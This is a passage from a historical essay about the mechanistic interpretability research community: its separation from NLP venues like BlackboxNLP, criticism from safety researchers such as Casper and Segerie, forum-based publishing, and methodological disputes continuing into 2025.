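BlackboxNLP's organisers tried to bring the sides together in Singapore on 7 December 2023. The *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023) lists an hour-long panel at the end of the day. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the panel was on mechanistic interpretability, that the organisers invited mechanistic researchers, and that the discussion covered the divide over venues. Nanda conceded that his community's new effort to publish at general machine learning conferences had not extended to specialised NLP tracks and workshops, though his own Othello paper was on the programme that day.

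Eleven months after the hour-long discussion, Saphra and Wiegreffe told an audience that members of the mechanistic community still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite outreach.

BlackboxNLP provides the best available evidence on what a shared workshop would have achieved. It ran every year from 2021 to 2023 and was open to most work on language models, but circuits researchers mostly didn't attend. A workshop at NeurIPS or ICML would have been easier for them to attend, since some were already submitting papers there, but NLP researchers would then have had to make the extra trip. Some, including Saphra, did so for the 2024 workshop in Vienna.

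### Criticism from the safety community

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who shared the mechanistic community's worries about AI. In early 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. He argued that researchers too often accepted an explanation because it looked right on a small task they had picked themselves. He wanted them to show that their tools could do something an engineer would need, such as finding a flaw planted in a network. He also thought that the safety community had become insular and was reinventing and renaming ideas from other fields. NLP researchers made some of the same criticisms, but Casper had little stake in defending their field.

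The charge of weak evaluation was only partly fair to the best papers. The indirect object and grokking papers had tested whether their explanations were accurate, but Casper was asking whether an explanation was useful, which few circuits papers had tried to show. The field later moved towards his standard, as seen in what the Vienna organisers asked for and in Google DeepMind's decision about sparse autoencoders.

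Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further in August 2023 with a post called "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability". He thought that most things people hoped to achieve with interpretability would be easier without it, and that the research could do harm. *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* is a transcript of his debate with Lucius, an interpretability researcher at the safety research organisation Apollo. Segerie began by claiming that using interpretability to catch a model in deception was infeasible. Lucius thought that researchers did not yet know the right units in which to describe a network, and that Segerie, by arguing about listing and checking every feature, was assuming they had already solved this harder problem.

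A workshop would have done little for Segerie's dispute, which is about what interpretability is for and who should spend time on it. He and Lucius also found a place to argue without one. A workshop could have helped more with Casper's complaint about evaluation, because organisers can ask for benchmarks and comparisons and give prizes for them. If someone had run the Vienna workshop in 2022, researchers might have started testing their methods against simpler ones a year or two earlier. But there were few results to test then, so the gain would have been limited.

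### What working outside the conferences allowed

The leading groups talked to each other even without a workshop. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* summarises discussions among some independent researchers and others at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind. Conjecture's team shared it in November 2022, with comments from several of the people involved, including Olah and Nanda, and nobody had to wait for a yearly deadline. The circle was limited, though, as all the organisations named are companies or non-profits. The team also said it was not reviewing past work.

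The forums let researchers publish quickly, and a workshop would not have changed that. It would not have stopped them from publishing long interactive articles either. Anthropic still publishes such articles on its own site, including the very long "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" in March 2025, eight months after the first workshop.

Researchers could also post negative and inconclusive results on forums, as with the inconclusive interim report on sparse autoencoders in December 2022. A conference would probably have rejected the report. A workshop might have accepted it, but the next NeurIPS was a year away. It is unclear whether forum authors published failures more often than academics did, because nobody seems to have counted.

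The largest benefit was that people without academic posts could enter the field. An early example is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced on LessWrong in 2020. It applies a model's final output step to its intermediate layers to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. The logit lens became a standard tool, and NLP researchers have since criticised it for giving an incomplete causal explanation, much as they would a published method.

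According to the AI alignment podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda had left Anthropic by early 2023 and was working as an independent researcher, producing resources to help build the field. These included a list of more than 200 research ideas, which Alignment Jam (2023) offered to participants in a 48-hour hackathon that January. He also mentored nine people at once through the MATS training programme, and said in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* that this had helped his own research.

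This route had its own barriers. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention student societies at elite universities, where people discussed existential risk and mechanistic interpretability over free meals. Someone outside these networks might never hear about the field. Those who did hear about it often learned only its recent history, because popular guides and tutorials tended to begin the literature on language models in 2021 or 2022. As late as April 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves) described the most accessible introductions as scattered across blogs and lists.

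A workshop could not have replaced the mentoring, which takes weeks, or the hackathons, which are free to join. It might have given newcomers a wider reading list, but a survey article would have done this better.

Isolation may have let circuits researchers pursue an unfashionable aim without first persuading reviewers who expected saliency maps or tests with human users, a freedom that a workshop would have put at risk. This is speculative, and NeurIPS accepted the causal abstraction paper in 2021, which is some evidence that reviewers would have been open to that aim.

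### Disputes that continued after 2024

The first workshop did not settle the meaning of "mechanistic". *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that researchers now often classify probing as a mechanistic method, although probing is older than the mechanistic community. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works.

The two sides now write together more. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Nanda and Conmy as coauthors with Casper, Geiger and Bau.

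Working together has not ended the disagreements. In a 2024 paper, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Geiger and Nanda argued that patching a single direction in a layer's activations can create an illusion, because the direction may affect the output only when somebody intervenes on it. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such effects follow naturally from how the model arranges its representations, and may reveal its true structure. Geiger co-wrote both the paper and the reply. Readers can compare the two arguments closely, which they can't do with most of the complaints from 2023, because those were short posts that seldom named the work they criticized.
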